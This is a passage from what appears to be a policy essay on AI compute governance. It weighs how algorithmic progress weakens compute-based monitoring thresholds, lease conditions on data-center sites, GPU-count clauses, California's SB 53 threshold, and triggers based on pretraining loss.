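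In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Some of those proposals assume governments can monitor every cluster big enough to matter. If that threshold falls quickly, unmonitored clusters will soon exceed it.

There are two good reasons to think the table is too pessimistic. First, in a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The most dangerous abilities may appear first in those models. Second, many algorithmic improvements work best in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run but fourfold in a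 run 100,000 times larger. A small developer would gain less from such a technique than the table assumes.

Besides training models, developers need chips to run experiments and serve customers. Kaplan still considers computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A group with 1,200 H100s might reproduce an old model, but it couldn't run millions of copies or keep up with a lab that tests thousands of ideas at once.

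A lease condition gives leverage over any developer that wants a gigawatt of power, even if no single training run needs that much, and the leading companies plainly want it. Algorithmic progress therefore does little to free OpenAI or Anthropic from conditions on their sites. It mostly frees smaller developers, who may never need a large site, and foreign developers, who can do more with the chips they already have.

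Conditions based on GPU counts or training compute can miss models they are meant to cover. The sample lease clause earlier applies to any model trained on more than 10,000 GPUs at the site. If one of Nvidia's current GPUs does the work of four H100s, a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs only about 8,000, so the clause would miss it. The 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53 has the same problem, since most of this year's Claude models would fall below it. A clause covering every model from any company with a large presence at the site would stay effective for longer.

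Government could also set the trigger by the model's ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response but listed drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Government would also have to get the number from the company or test the model, because loss can't be read from a power meter or a shipping record.
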